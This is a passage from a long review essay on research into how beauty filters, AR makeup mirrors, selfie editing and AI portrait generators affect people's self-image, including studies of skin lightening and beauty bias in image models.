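In the second experiment, 76 women at a Norwegian business school looked at themselves in the same makeup without being asked to describe anything. The gap shrank by 1.40 points among women with low appearance self-esteem (interval 0.34 to 2.48), but did not clearly change among those with high self-esteem. The women with low self-esteem lowered their ideal by 1.20 points but did not think they were any more attractive. Averaged across all the women, the AR mirror had no significant effect.

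Later that year, the researchers summarized their work for Harvard Business Review in *How AR Filters Impact People's Self-Image* (2021). They wrote that people with lower self-esteem may feel better after using an AR filter, while those with higher self-esteem are more likely to feel worse. But neither experiment found both effects. The first comes from the Norwegian experiment and the second from the British one.

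In both experiments, though, each extra point of appearance self-esteem made the effect of the makeup less favourable by about 0.8 points. Based on the published coefficients, the effect turned from good to bad at a score of about 3.7 in the British experiment and 5.7 in the Norwegian one. For a woman who scored 4.7, the British results predict that her gap would widen by about 0.8 points, and the Norwegian results predict that it would narrow by about the same amount. The label "low" self-esteem can also mislead, because in the Norwegian sample it meant a score of around 4, the middle of the scale.

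Javornik and colleagues think the instructions explain the discrepancy, because describing your face draws attention to how you actually look, while a casual glance leaves more room to imagine looking different. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the experiments differed in other ways. The Norwegian women kept the AR mirror running beside the computer while they answered the questions, so some may have been rating their face with the virtual makeup on. The samples also came from different countries. With 76 women in one experiment and about 80 in the two mirror groups of the other, chance could also have shifted the crossing point a good deal.

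#### Choosing the colours

A third experiment, with 123 women in Britain, added a version of the AR mirror in which women could change the lipstick and eyeshadow on their own faces. The other women picked colours from a palette on a computer without seeing them applied. Again there was no overall effect on actual attractiveness, ideal attractiveness or the gap between them. But women with high appearance self-esteem rated the preset makeup as a poorer match for their ideal look, 1.51 points below the rating similar women gave their own bare faces. The researchers also found an indirect effect in which this poorer match widened the ideal–actual gap, but that inference has the same weakness as the mediation results for the slimming filter.

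The negative results may have a less psychological explanation, which is that the makeup didn't suit everyone. Before the experiments, 57 online raters judged photos of four women with and without it. Attractiveness ratings rose clearly for one woman and perhaps for another, with no clear gain for the other two. A woman who likes her bare face also has good reason to dislike makeup she didn't choose. Letting participants change two of the products did not remove the effect, but the rest of the look stayed fixed.

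Women who used the adjustable mirror rated their enjoyment of the task at 5.40 out of 7, compared with 4.28 for women with an ordinary mirror, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. Women with low appearance self-esteem also became more interested in imagining new versions of themselves. A developer who tested only enjoyment would probably have been pleased with the feature, and would have missed the reaction of the women who already liked their looks.

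### Liking the edited picture

People who retouch their own photos usually end up with pictures they like better. In *Digital selfie editing shows sex specific associations between processing biases and life satisfaction*, Hung, Feldborg and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 students at Tsinghua University in Beijing and analysed results from 42 women and 46 men. Each person took a selfie in a studio, rated their satisfaction with it from 0 to 100, edited it in the Meitu app and rated the new version. They could change only their eyes, nose and mouth. The researchers promised them a printed copy and encouraged them to imagine sharing it on social media.

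Average satisfaction was 54.8 for the unedited selfies and 66.1 for the edited ones, a rise of about half a standard deviation. Women and men edited to a similar extent, and the rise did not differ significantly between them.

Hung and colleagues describe this as greater satisfaction with one's face, but the students rated only pictures. After the editing, nobody rated their own face or rated the original selfie again. Suppose a student gives the original selfie 55 and the edited version 66, then looks in a mirror. She might rate her face at 60 because the editing has put her in a good mood, at 55 because nothing has changed, or at 50 because her real nose now looks wide. The experiment would have produced the same result in all three cases.

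There was also no group that spent the same time on something else and then rated a second, unedited selfie. Everyone rated the original first, knew which picture was which, and had just edited it to be more appealing, as instructed, so they were unlikely to prefer the original. Some of the rise could therefore reflect the instruction or pride in the work rather than a real improvement in the picture.

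The students then did a speeded task that measured a less deliberate response. They learned to pair one geometric shape with their selfie and another with a stranger's, then had to judge quickly whether each pair they saw was correct. They handled both versions of their own face more efficiently than the stranger's. There was no clear difference between the edited and unedited versions, so the students did not need an hour to get used to the edited face before treating it as their own. People may still process the two differently, since the estimates leaned slightly toward the edited selfie in both sexes. The result suggests that a moderately edited face is still close enough to one's own for social self-comparison to be possible.

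Hung and colleagues also looked for links with life satisfaction. Women who liked their edited selfies more but processed the unedited ones faster tended to be less satisfied with life, while women who both liked the edited selfies more and processed them faster tended to be more satisfied. Men showed no such pattern. The finding depends on a three-way interaction in a sample of 88, so it is best treated as a hypothesis for a larger study. It is also a correlation, so it doesn't show whether half an hour of using Meitu affects life satisfaction.

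### Which changes people accept as their own

An edited face can become an ideal only if it remains believable. In *Mirror, Mirror on My Phone* (Fribourg and colleagues, 2021), participants saw themselves through AR filters that changed the size or position of their eyes, the shape of their face or the angle of their eyebrows, or that added objects such as glasses. They rated the personality, emotion, appeal and intelligence that each face conveyed. The filters' relative effects resembled those in earlier research on how people judge other people's faces. Deforming the face also weakened participants' belief that the image was their own, an effect specific to looking at oneself.

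This complicates the prediction that stronger edits do more harm. A stronger filter may widen the gap between the real and filtered faces but also make the filtered one easier to dismiss. If so, the most harmful setting could be somewhere in the middle, where people want the improvement and still find it believable. The slimming filter that Schroeder called subtle may have been close to that point. Nobody has shown this directly, and a test would need to vary the strength of one filter while keeping everything else the same.

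Makeup alone can make people doubt an image. In the third AR-mirror experiment, women rated how accurately the screen represented them at 5.44 out of 7 with the ordinary mirror and 2.49 with the preset makeup. They knew the picture was altered, yet some still changed how they saw themselves. Belief in an image probably has at least two parts, recognising the face as one's own and thinking that one really looks like that, and a filter may affect them separately. In *To beautify or uglify!*, Dijkslag, Block Santos and colleagues (2024) studied whether self-identification and self-esteem moderate how beautifying and uglifying filters affect body satisfaction.

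### Null and positive results

Some filter studies found no change. Hung and colleagues cite a 2021 study of Snapchat lenses by Burnell, Kurup and Underwood in which filters had no effect on people's satisfaction with their appearance. The second and third AR-mirror experiments also found no overall effect, although opposite effects on different women can cancel out in an average. Theuvenet's experiment, with 11 participants, was too small to be evidence either way.

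The largest benefit comes from a feature that hides the face altogether. Soman and colleagues describe an experiment by Sinlapanuntakul and Zachry (2025) with 32 students and recent graduates, in eight groups of people who already knew each other. Each group played collaborative games over ordinary video and again as Memoji, cartoon heads that copy a user's expressions, and the order varied between groups. Self-esteem was 1.05 standard deviations higher with the avatars. In interviews, participants said the avatars made them less self-conscious but made emotions harder to express and read.

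An effect that size in such a small sample is probably an overestimate. The avatar calls also took place on FaceTime and the ordinary ones on Zoom, so the software differed as well as the face. Still, the result fits the self-objectification account, in which inspecting one's own face causes the harm. Most participants said their avatar represented their actual self, and only eight of the 32 made an ideal one. The benefit may therefore come from a break from looking at oneself, which a video-call service could also offer by hiding the self-view.

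Experiments with other people's pictures are less relevant, but they help show what is different about seeing one's own. In *#nofilter How beauty filters affect the internalization of beauty ideals*, a student thesis at Utrecht University, 103 women looked at AI-generated pictures of women with or without a beauty filter. Contrary to expectation, the two groups did not differ. This is consistent with the idea that a stranger's filtered face has little effect on viewers, although a single set of pictures may be too brief an exposure to change someone's beauty ideals.

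*The “ideal versus real” social media posts increase female adults’ body appreciation* (2026) reports an online experiment with 265 women, whose average age was about 21. Their body appreciation rose after they saw posts that paired an idealised image with an unedited counterpart. This counts somewhat against the prediction that a side-by-side "before" and "after" makes people feel worse. But the posts exposed someone else's editing, while an app shows people their own shortcomings, so the benefit may not carry over.

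Research on people's responses to their own filtered faces has only begun to measure body appreciation. Soman and colleagues point to a 2026 experiment by Dietel and Vocks that applied beauty filters to participants' own faces and to other people's. The experiment included the Body Appreciation Scale-2 but did not treat body appreciation as an outcome of the filter exposure. Measuring it beforehand could reveal whether people with high body appreciation are less affected by a filter. To find out whether a filter changes body appreciation, researchers would also have to measure it afterwards, preferably with the state version of the scale.

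### Why the experiments disagree

| Study | Edit to the participant's own face | Comparison | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz | Live slimming filter | Another person using the filter; a blue tint | More comparison and a preference for the filtered image; harm to body image inferred mostly through mediation |
| Javornik and colleagues, first experiment | Preset virtual makeup, with close attention to the face | Ordinary mirror; no mirror | Wider gap for women with high appearance self-esteem |
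| Javornik and colleagues, second experiment | The same makeup, seen casually | Ordinary mirror | Narrower gap for women with low appearance self-esteem |
| Javornik and colleagues, third experiment | Preset or adjustable makeup | Ordinary mirror | No overall change in the gap; poorer match with the ideal for women with high appearance self-esteem; more enjoyment when adjustable |
| Hung and colleagues | Retouched eyes, nose and mouth | The same person's unedited selfie | Edited picture liked more |
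| *Mirror, Mirror on My Phone* | Reshaped features or added objects | Other filters | Less belief in the image when the face was deformed |
| Sinlapanuntakul and Zachry | Cartoon avatar | Ordinary video call | Higher self-esteem |
| Theuvenet | Flattering live filter | Unflattering live filter | Inconclusive |

Some of these disagreements disappear when we compare the outcomes each study measured. People can like an edited selfie and still feel worse about their face, and Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz's participants may have experienced both. The avatar result doesn't contradict theirs either, because a cartoon head doesn't show people a slimmer version of themselves to envy.

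The same filter can appear to raise or lower people's answers to the same question, depending on what it is compared with. In the first AR-mirror experiment, women rated their own attractiveness at an average of 3.83 out of 7 after using an ordinary mirror and 3.22 after seeing themselves in the AR makeup, so the makeup appears harmful. But women who only thought about their faces, with no mirror, averaged 2.81, and compared with them, the makeup appears to raise ratings by about 0.4 points. Each group had around 30 to 40 women, so both differences could be due to chance. Even so, a company's claim that its filter "boosts confidence" means little unless the company says what it compared the filter with.

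Differences in the participants matter too. Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz tested adults with an average age of 36, many of whom had grown up without filters, while most of the other experiments used students. Students who have seen their filtered faces hundreds of times may react less to seeing one more, or may have adopted the filtered face as their ideal long before the experiment. A short experiment would then find little change, even if filters had already affected them a great deal.

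The conflict between the British and Norwegian makeup experiments is harder to resolve, because the instructions, the timing of the questions and the women's self-esteem all differed. An experiment could separate the effects of these differences by giving everyone the same makeup, randomly asking half to describe their faces, and randomly switching the mirror off for half before the questions begin. It would need several hundred women to test whether the effect depends on self-esteem.

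## What habitual filter use is linked to over time

A ten-minute experiment can't reproduce years of seeing your own edited face, so researchers who study habitual filter use have mostly asked people how often they edit their photos and how they feel about their looks. Some have asked once, and others twice, several months apart. A few have instead tested whether people who see a lot of altered faces start to perceive faces differently. None of the surveys randomly assigned people to use filters, so something other than filter use may explain the links they found.

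### Editing and feeling attractive

*How photo editing in social media shapes self-perceived attractiveness and self-esteem* (Ozimek, Lainas and colleagues, 2023) surveyed a German sample of 403 adults with Instagram accounts, most of whom were students and nearly four in five of whom were women. Participants answered five questions about how often they used filters and editing apps, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The average was 1.89, so most of them rarely edited their photos.

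People who edited more felt slightly less attractive, with a correlation of −0.146 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no link. If two participants were chosen at random, the one who edited more would also feel less attractive about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no link.

Editing was also associated with more self-objectification (0.221) and more comparison with other people's looks (0.238). Both results are consistent with the proposed ways editing could cause harm. The comparison questions were about other people's bodies, so we can't tell from them whether heavy editors compare themselves with their own edited pictures.

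Ozimek and colleagues found no direct link between editing and self-esteem, but they did find an indirect one. People who edited more also self-objectified and compared themselves with others more, felt less attractive, and in turn had lower self-esteem. This indirect effect was −0.020, which is too small for anyone to notice in themselves. It also comes from a mediation analysis in which none of the steps was tested with random assignment.

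Two surveys by Garg and colleagues (2026), with 468 and 312 users of AI beauty filters, found much stronger links. According to the review by Soman and colleagues, heavier use predicted worse body image at that moment (0.650), more fear of having one's appearance judged (0.388) and lower appearance self-esteem (0.252). The first coefficient means that someone whose filter use is one standard deviation above average would be expected to score about two thirds of a standard deviation worse than average on body image. The review reports all three coefficients as positive, even where it describes the outcome as lower, so higher scores presumably meant worse results on each scale.

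The German survey found a link of about 0.15, while Garg and colleagues found one of 0.65, and the gap is hard to explain. Garg and colleagues used structural equation modelling, which estimates the links between traits after removing random error from the answers, and this makes coefficients larger. But a similar correction raises the German correlation only to about 0.18. The rest of the difference must come from the people surveyed, the questions or the way the researchers built their models. For example, if questions about filters mention wanting to look better, the answers will overlap with answers about body image regardless of any effect filters have.

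### Why people use filters

Why people use filters may matter more than how often they use them. In *What lies behind the filter* (2022), Javornik, Marder and colleagues interviewed ten people and then surveyed 536 about AR face filters on Instagram. They distinguished three ways people present themselves with a filter: as they would like to be (ideal), as they really are (true), and as someone or something different (transformed).

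| Motive | Link to self-acceptance | Link to positive mood |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal self | −0.269 | Not given in the review |
| True self | 0.145 | 0.103 |
| Transformed self | 0.148 | 0.160 |

The coefficients come from the review by Soman and colleagues, and the review's notation suggests they are in the questionnaires' original units. If so, a person who scores one point higher on the idealising motive, with the same scores on the other motives, would be expected to score about a quarter of a point lower on self-acceptance. Another study in the review similarly linked appearance-enhancing filters, but not "goofy" ones, to body dissatisfaction.

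The survey by Javornik and colleagues included only people who used filters, so it can't show that idealising use is worse than no use. Asking people why they use filters may also partly measure whether they already like how they look.

The survey's results on motives support this interpretation. Seven of the nine motives predicted how much people used filters, but wanting to show one's true self and silliness did not. So people with a stronger true-self motive were more self-accepting without being noticeably heavier users. These results don't show that a filter marketed as "the real you" makes people accept themselves.

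The results still matter for anyone who monitors a feature, because a count of how often people open a filter combines users who want to hide their faces with users who want a novelty effect, such as a lizard face.

### Six months in the lives of 339 Chinese women

*Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media* is a panel study, in which the same people answer the same questions more than once. Researchers surveyed women aged 18 to 35 who regularly used Weibo, Xiaohongshu or Douyin (the Chinese counterpart of TikTok), and surveyed 339 of them again six months later. The women rated their appearance anxiety, which is worry about not meeting beauty standards and being judged for it. They also rated statements about filters, such as "I always use beauty or filter functions before posting selfies or photos of myself".

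#### How a cross-lagged model works

The researchers analysed the answers with a cross-lagged panel model, which consists of two equations:

later anxiety = a × earlier anxiety + b × earlier filter use

later filter use = c × earlier filter use + d × earlier anxiety

Both equations also adjust for age, education and body mass index (BMI). The coefficients of interest are b and d, which link filter use or anxiety at the start to the other six months later. Including the earlier level of the outcome is meant to account for anxious people's tendency to stay anxious. Without it, filter use could predict later anxiety only because anxious women used more filters at the start.

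The published correlations show how this works. Earlier filter use correlated at 0.57 with later anxiety. Some of that link runs through earlier anxiety, which correlated at 0.46 with earlier filter use and at 0.47 with later anxiety. Taking this part out and rescaling gives:

b = (0.57 − 0.46 × 0.47) / (1 − 0.46²) ≈ 0.45

The full model produced almost the same result. The women also reported how often they looked for beauty information online and how much they sought likes and compliments for their looks. The researchers ran a separate model for each behaviour.

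| Behaviour | Earlier anxiety to later behaviour | Earlier behaviour to later anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Using beauty filters | 0.280 | 0.446 |
| Looking for beauty information | 0.394 | 0.377 |
| Seeking feedback on one's looks | 0.305 | 0.499 |

For filters, both directions were statistically clear. The 95% confidence interval was 0.189 to 0.371 for anxiety predicting filter use and 0.339 to 0.553 for filter use predicting anxiety. If two women were equally anxious at the start but one scored a standard deviation higher on filter use, the model predicts that she will be about half a point more anxious than the other six months later, on a five-point scale. That would be a substantial effect if filters caused it.

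#### What the model leaves open

Adjusting for earlier anxiety removes less confounding than it appears to. Suppose two women both score 3 out of 5 for anxiety in March, but one of them usually scores 4 and is having a good week. If long-standing perfectionism makes people both anxious and fond of filters, she is more likely to be the heavier filter user of the two. When her score returns to 4 by September, her filter use will have predicted the rise without causing it.

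The researchers did not measure perfectionism, depression, general self-esteem or social anxiety, any of which could be a shared cause of anxiety and filter use. They tried to allow for lasting differences between the women by assuming that a fixed share of the variation in each score was permanent. The links in both directions remained when they set that share at 25%, 40% or 55%. But they also assumed that the permanent parts of anxiety and filter use correlate at 0.46, the same as the raw scores. A strong shared cause could make the permanent parts correlate much more strongly.

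Some of the correlations are also strange. Later anxiety was more closely related to earlier filter use (0.57) than to earlier anxiety (0.47), although a person's earlier score on a questionnaire is usually the best guide to their later score. A permanent trait such as perfectionism doesn't easily explain this, because it should link filter use and anxiety at least as strongly on the same day as six months apart, and the same-day correlations were only 0.46 and 0.48. A delayed effect of filters would fit the pattern, but so would an unusual sample. The study needs repeating before anyone relies on the size of its coefficients.

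The separate models may also overstate the importance of filters, because women who use filters a lot tend to seek feedback and beauty information too. When a single regression on the published correlations includes all three behaviours, but not age, education or BMI, the filter coefficient falls from 0.45 to about 0.28. In that regression, earlier anxiety barely predicts later anxiety (0.07), which is another reason for caution.

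The women's average anxiety fell over the six months, from 3.38 to 3.10, while their filter use hardly changed, so it would be misleading to describe the result as a vicious circle in which anxiety leads to filter use and filter use leads to more anxiety. The fall doesn't contradict the model, because its coefficients describe which women end up more anxious than others, not how the average changes. It can't be due to anxious women leaving the study, because both averages come from the same 339 women. The 50 women who dropped out had been less anxious at the start than those who stayed.

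The researchers expected women who were good at recognising altered images to be less affected by the fear of being judged, but found no reliable sign of this. In an exploratory test, the link between that fear and later filter use was stronger among these women. One possible reason is that a woman who knows everyone else is using a filter feels more exposed without one. The stronger link was the only clear result among three such tests, so it may be due to chance.

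Women who used filters more were more anxious about their looks, both at the time and later. A platform can use this finding without knowing whether filters cause the anxiety. If the same is true of other populations, a company should expect the most frequent users of its beauty filter to include a disproportionate number of anxious people, and an average across all users will give them too little weight.

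Other panel studies of adults are less directly relevant. The University of Pisa's *Is social media taking over your life* surveyed 216 Italian students aged 18 to 33 twice, four months apart, about problematic social media use and bodily dissociation, a feeling of being disconnected from one's body. It did not focus on filters, so it can't separate the effect of editing one's face from the effect of spending a lot of time online. A better study would survey people at least three times and measure filter use from the records that platforms already have.

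### Whether altered faces change what looks normal

Habitual use might also affect people by changing how they perceive faces. After people look at a strongly stretched face for a while, they tend to pick a slightly stretched version as the real one, and the real one looks squashed. Psychologists call this visual adaptation. One explanation is that the brain keeps a running average of the faces it has seen and judges new ones against it. If filtered faces shift that average, ordinary faces, including one's own, could start to look rough or badly proportioned.

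Buerling and colleagues tested part of this idea in the experiments with blurred and sharpened photos of celebrities. Each experiment had 48 participants in three groups. The blurring filter smoothed the skin and left the eyes and mouth alone, much as a beauty filter does. Participants saw heavily altered or unaltered faces for two to four seconds at a time, about 18 minutes in total, and picked the original from pairs of photos.

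| Faces people had been looking at | Delay before the test | Chose a slightly blurred photo over the original | Chose a slightly sharpened photo over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly blurred | 0.3 seconds | 17% | 71% |
| Strongly sharpened | 0.3 seconds | 4% | 90% |
| Strongly blurred | 5 minutes | 28% | 67% |
| Strongly sharpened | 5 minutes | 13% | 80% |

The blurred and sharpened groups differed by 1.14 standard deviations after 0.3 seconds and by 0.84 after five minutes, which are large effects for psychology. In the five-minute experiment, the effect was no weaker in the second half of the test than in the first. The overall test at three seconds narrowly missed significance, but the difference between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations, about the same as after five minutes.

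But the shift was only relative, because even after looking at blurred faces, people in the first experiment rejected the slightly blurred photo more than four times out of five. They mainly became less likely to mistake a sharpened photo for the original. Averaged over both kinds of trial, they picked the original 56% of the time, compared with 53% for people who had looked at sharpened faces, so the blurred faces did not leave them worse at the task than the sharpened ones did.

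People who had seen only unaltered photos also strongly favoured the sharpened versions. Most of these participants were in their twenties, and if years of seeing smoothed skin on social media had made it look normal to them, they might have favoured smoother versions instead. This is only weak evidence against a lasting shift, because people may take visible pores as a sign that a photo is unedited.

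Nobody in these experiments judged their own face. Adaptation carried over from one celebrity's face to another's, so it could plausibly affect how people see their own. But people know their own face much better than a celebrity's and feel differently about it, so the effect might not extend to it. The blending task, in which people look for their own unedited face, could test this if participants first looked at smoothed faces of other people.

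The experiments also did not test filters that reshape the face. Buerling and colleagues cite earlier research in which changes to the distance between the eyes and mouth affected people's judgements for a day, and sometimes for up to a week. Filters that slim the jaw or enlarge the eyes might therefore have longer-lasting effects than filters that only smooth the skin. That earlier research also used familiar faces, so it too does not show how changes to people's own faces affect them.

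Laboratory adaptation experiments show that looking at altered faces for a fairly short time can change which photo seems real for at least several minutes, but they don't show that the effect builds up with daily use. Someone who uses a filter for ten minutes and then goes to work sees unfiltered faces for the rest of the day, which may shift their sense of normal back. Participants also didn't report which face they preferred or how they felt about their own, so the experiments don't show whether getting used to smooth skin would make someone unhappy with their pores or bored with the filter.

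### Instagram and the feeling that a face is one's own

*Blurring the boundaries of the self* (Sansoni, Portingale and colleagues, 2026) examined a different kind of perception, the sense that a body or face belongs to oneself. The study recruited 95 young adults with an average age of about 26. According to The Week, participants had used Instagram for an average of 7.6 years and spent about an hour a day on it.

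In virtual reality, participants saw a stranger's face while researchers matched what the participants felt to what they saw, which leads some people to feel that the face is their own. Participants also experienced a similar illusion with a whole virtual body. Those who had used Instagram for more years felt more strongly that the stranger's face was theirs and that they were located inside it. Daily time on Instagram was not linked to the strength of these feelings.

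Beauty filter users, by contrast, had a stronger illusion with the virtual body, especially a stronger feeling of controlling it, but filter use was not linked to the illusion with the face. This fits poorly with the idea that filtering one's face loosens the sense of which face is one's own, since that effect should have appeared with the face. The Week reports that only a small proportion of participants used filters and that the researchers called the finding exploratory. The researchers had not asked how often people used filters, which kinds they used or why.

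Chance could plausibly explain these results. Three measures of Instagram use and at least six outcomes make 18 or more possible links, so one or two false positives would not be surprising. The result for years of use is a little more convincing because it appeared for two related feelings, ownership and location. Even so, people more susceptible to such illusions may also be more drawn to a visual platform and stay on it longer.

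Sansoni and colleagues found no significant relationship between body image concerns and any of their Instagram measures, including filter use. This doesn't conflict with the German survey, because reliably detecting a correlation as small as −0.146 takes about 370 people, and their sample was a quarter of that size.

In *Could Social Media Affect Who We Are* (2026), lead researcher Sansoni suggests that years of looking at edited pictures may lead people to rely more on how they look and less on internal signals such as heartbeat and posture. But participants who had used Instagram more were no worse at sensing their own heartbeat. Sansoni adds that the result does not mean social media makes people lose their identity, and that nobody yet knows whether such changes are a risk or an adaptation to digital life.

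A stronger illusion isn't harmful in itself. *Rethinking the bodily self*, a paper on the face illusion in women at risk of eating disorders, describes research on body illusions as a possible treatment. After people with anorexia experienced a healthy-weight virtual body as their own, they overestimated their size less and were less dissatisfied with their bodies, at least for a while.

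## AI-generated portraits of oneself

An AI portrait, unlike a live filter, is a still picture of a scene that never took place. The app Remini, for example, asks for several photos of one person (at least eight, in the version from late 2023), trains a model on them and returns new pictures of that person in other outfits, hairstyles or settings. Chatbots can produce similar pictures from a single photo and a written request.

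Users can ask for any change they can describe, and keep asking until they get a picture they like. Choosing among versions can idealise a face even if the model doesn't. Suppose a model's pictures of someone vary randomly in how flattering they are, following a normal curve centred on a true likeness. The most flattering of four pictures will on average be about one standard deviation above the typical one, and the most flattering of 100 will be about 2.5 standard deviations above it.

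People don't always want the most attractive portrait of themselves. *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (Long, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people choosing a photo for professional use favoured looking competent and trustworthy over looking attractive.

### Changes nobody asked for

Users complained about unrequested changes before today's models existed. Portrait AI, an app from early 2020, turned selfies into portraits resembling eighteenth-century European paintings. Within months, users noticed that it made people of colour look white, according to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023). The app's makers later apologized in its description and explained that the training portraits mostly showed Europeans, but the problem remained.

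Lensa, whose avatars became popular in late 2022, used the image model Stable Diffusion. Some women reported that Lensa had undressed or sexualised them in pictures made from ordinary selfies. These reports can't show how often this happened, but research on Stable Diffusion makes them plausible. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) scored the model's pictures of women on how "sexy" they were, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.11 for women from the UK and 0.63 for Latin American women. The women in these pictures were invented, so the scores don't measure what Lensa did to its users.

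The evidence that portrait apps make people look slimmer is mostly anecdotal. Long and colleagues cite a 2023 news article in which some Remini users said the app was editing their bodies beyond recognition.

#### Lighter skin

Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured changes in skin tone more carefully in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*. They gave 84 portraits to three image editors that anyone can download and asked for changes such as showing the person as a doctor, a cleaner or a wheelchair user. They never asked for a change of race or skin tone. Two AI models then compared each of the 5,040 results with the original.

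Skin came out lighter in 62% to 71% of the pictures, depending on the editor. The share was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for white people. The AI judges also rated 14% of the edits of Indian people as showing at least a possible change of race, compared with 1% of the edits of white people.

The cause may be partly technical, because an editor that pulls every photo toward the same exposure would also lighten dark faces most. The change also looked smaller to people than the percentages suggest. Human raters who scored 500 of the pictures also saw a difference between racial groups, but the average shift toward lighter skin in their scores was only about a third of that in the AI judges' scores.

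Pictures of invented people show a less uniform pattern. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), participants placed 86.5% of generated images in the lighter half of a six-step skin-type scale. But some participants in *Imagining the Far East* (2025) complained that image models made East Asian women's skin too dark. Others objected to the Western makeup, sharp facial bones and flawless skin, and to the models drawing young women by default.

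#### Edits that spread

Current commercial image editors can also change more of a face than the user requests. For *Localize, Don't Beautify* (2026), Ilyosbekov used five of them, including versions of GPT Image and Nano Banana, to preview either a facelift-style change to the jaw and neck or a nose job on 15 synthetic faces. The instructions prohibited any other changes, explicitly including skin smoothing and wrinkle removal.

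The median colour difference was 6.6 units in the area the editor was supposed to change and 3.1 in the forehead, brows and eyes, which should have stayed the same. Some of the facelift previews visibly smoothed the forehead and the skin around the eyes. One editor, FLUX 3, left the rest of the face almost untouched when it reshaped a nose, but it mostly returned the original picture when asked for a facelift. This was a small pilot with one output per condition, and a colour difference alone doesn't show that a change was flattering.

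Ilyosbekov also tested a simple remedy that needs no access to the model. Software cuts the area of the requested edit out of the edited photo and pastes it onto the original. This reduced the median unwanted change from 3.1 units to 0.04. A company that offers photo editing could do the same, but the method can't work for a wholly new portrait, which has no original photo to paste onto.

A written description of the person may help more with portraits. When Seo and colleagues described the person's skin tone, face shape and features in the request, the race-change score fell, on a 1-to-5 scale, by 1.48 points for Black people and 0.06 for white people. They tested this on edited photos with one editor, so a portrait service would need to check that it also works for new images.

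### Why image models beautify people

Image models tend to generate attractive people without being asked. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 image generators with prompts that named a gender, an ethnic or national group, or an occupation, but never mentioned looks. American adults then rated the attractiveness of a sample of the faces alongside photographs of real people. The photographs averaged 3.10 out of 7. Faces from all 23 generators with enough ratings scored 0.34 to 2.06 points higher.

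Newer models may still beautify people. When software scored attractiveness, the gap between generated and photographed faces shrank across successive releases from OpenAI and Midjourney. When people rated the faces, the gap changed little for OpenAI and grew for Midjourney. Anyone who checks a portrait feature only with automated scores could therefore conclude too early that it has stopped beautifying people.

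The software also gave white faces higher scores than Black faces, and on all three measures the difference was larger among generated faces than among photographs. Bias in the software can't fully explain the larger difference, since the same software scored both sets. A portrait generator might therefore flatter white users more than Black users. But the generated faces in this study were invented, while a portrait has to resemble a real person, which should limit how much the model can change the face.

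#### What an "athlete" looks like

AI-generated bodies show a similar pattern. University of Toronto researchers coded 300 images of athletes and non-athletes from Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. In *How AI's distorted body ideals could contribute to body dysmorphia* (2026), Thibodeau, Sabiston and Gollish report that 98.4% of the athletes were lean and 93.4% were muscular. All the athletes wore revealing clothing. Across both groups, every woman looked young and 87.5% of the women looked thin. None of the 300 images showed a visible disability, wrinkles or baldness. When the prompt didn't specify a sex, 90% of the athletes were male, according to the University of Toronto's *New KPE study investigates the ideal body, according to AI* (2025).

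Many real athletes are also young, lean and muscular, so the figures would be more informative if compared with those for a matching set of photographs. The absence of wrinkles and disabilities is harder to explain that way. The study also didn't test whether a model gives the same body to users who ask to be shown as athletes, or how they would feel about it. Portrait apps need that test because many uploaded photos show only a face, so the model has to generate the body.

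#### How people's preferences shape the models

Part of the explanation may be how developers improve image models. People compare generated pictures and pick the better one, and developers train a scoring model to predict those choices. They can then adjust the image model to produce pictures that score well. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) tested whether this process rewards beauty.

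In one study, 47 people ranked faces that were supposedly all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, they tended to give higher ranks to faces they found more attractive, even when asked to judge only image quality. Four of five scoring models had a similar bias. Of 40 facial attributes, attractiveness had the strongest link with their scores.

Mannering and colleagues then asked an image generator for "a photo of an unattractive face" and used one of these scoring models to guide it. The predicted attractiveness of the result rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tuning image models in this way also made faces younger and more feminine. The experiments show how training can make a model produce flattering portraits without anyone intending it, and why a written instruction may not prevent this. They used openly available models, so they don't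 prove that every portrait app works this way.

### What research shows about the person in the portrait

The best available review, by Soman and colleagues, has no direct evidence on whether a flattering AI portrait pleases the person it depicts, makes them unhappy with their real face or does neither. They searched two databases for studies published between January 2021 and May 2026, and their search terms included AI-generated images. None of the eight studies they selected tested a generative portrait. The studies covered beauty filters, live AR filters, Memoji and virtual humans based on body scans.

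Soman and colleagues class only one of the eight, the slimming-filter study by Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz, as a randomised experiment. This slightly understates the evidence, because they count the three AR-mirror experiments together as a multi-study report and the Memoji experiment as mixed methods. They treat even the slimming-filter result as an initial finding that needs confirmation, and warn that many of the samples were not representative and came mainly from India, the US and the UK.

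Two of the eight studies examined something fairly close to AI portraits. In the smaller of their two surveys, Garg and colleagues questioned users of a single AI photo editor, but the app retouches existing photos and the survey had no comparison group. Fiedler and colleagues showed 60 people a lifelike virtual human based on a scan of their own body. Participants identified with it more strongly than with a generic figure and judged its weight more accurately. This suggests people can accept a computer-made likeness as themselves, but the figure wasn't idealised, and the study didn't examine whether seeing it made participants feel better or worse.

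The review's search ended in May 2026 and covered only English-language publications, so it may have missed relevant experiments. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) describes a method that could be adapted to study body image. To encourage exercise, software put each participant's face onto a body of their chosen ideal type in a short exercise video. A body-image study could show one group the ideal body and another a body like their own, then ask both groups how they feel about their real bodies.

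### How viewers judge AI headshots

Long and colleagues studied professional-looking headshots, a popular use of portrait apps, in a preregistered experiment with 817 US adults. They used Remini to make AI portraits of 12 people from stock photos. Each participant rated three pictures, either all AI portraits or all real professional photos.

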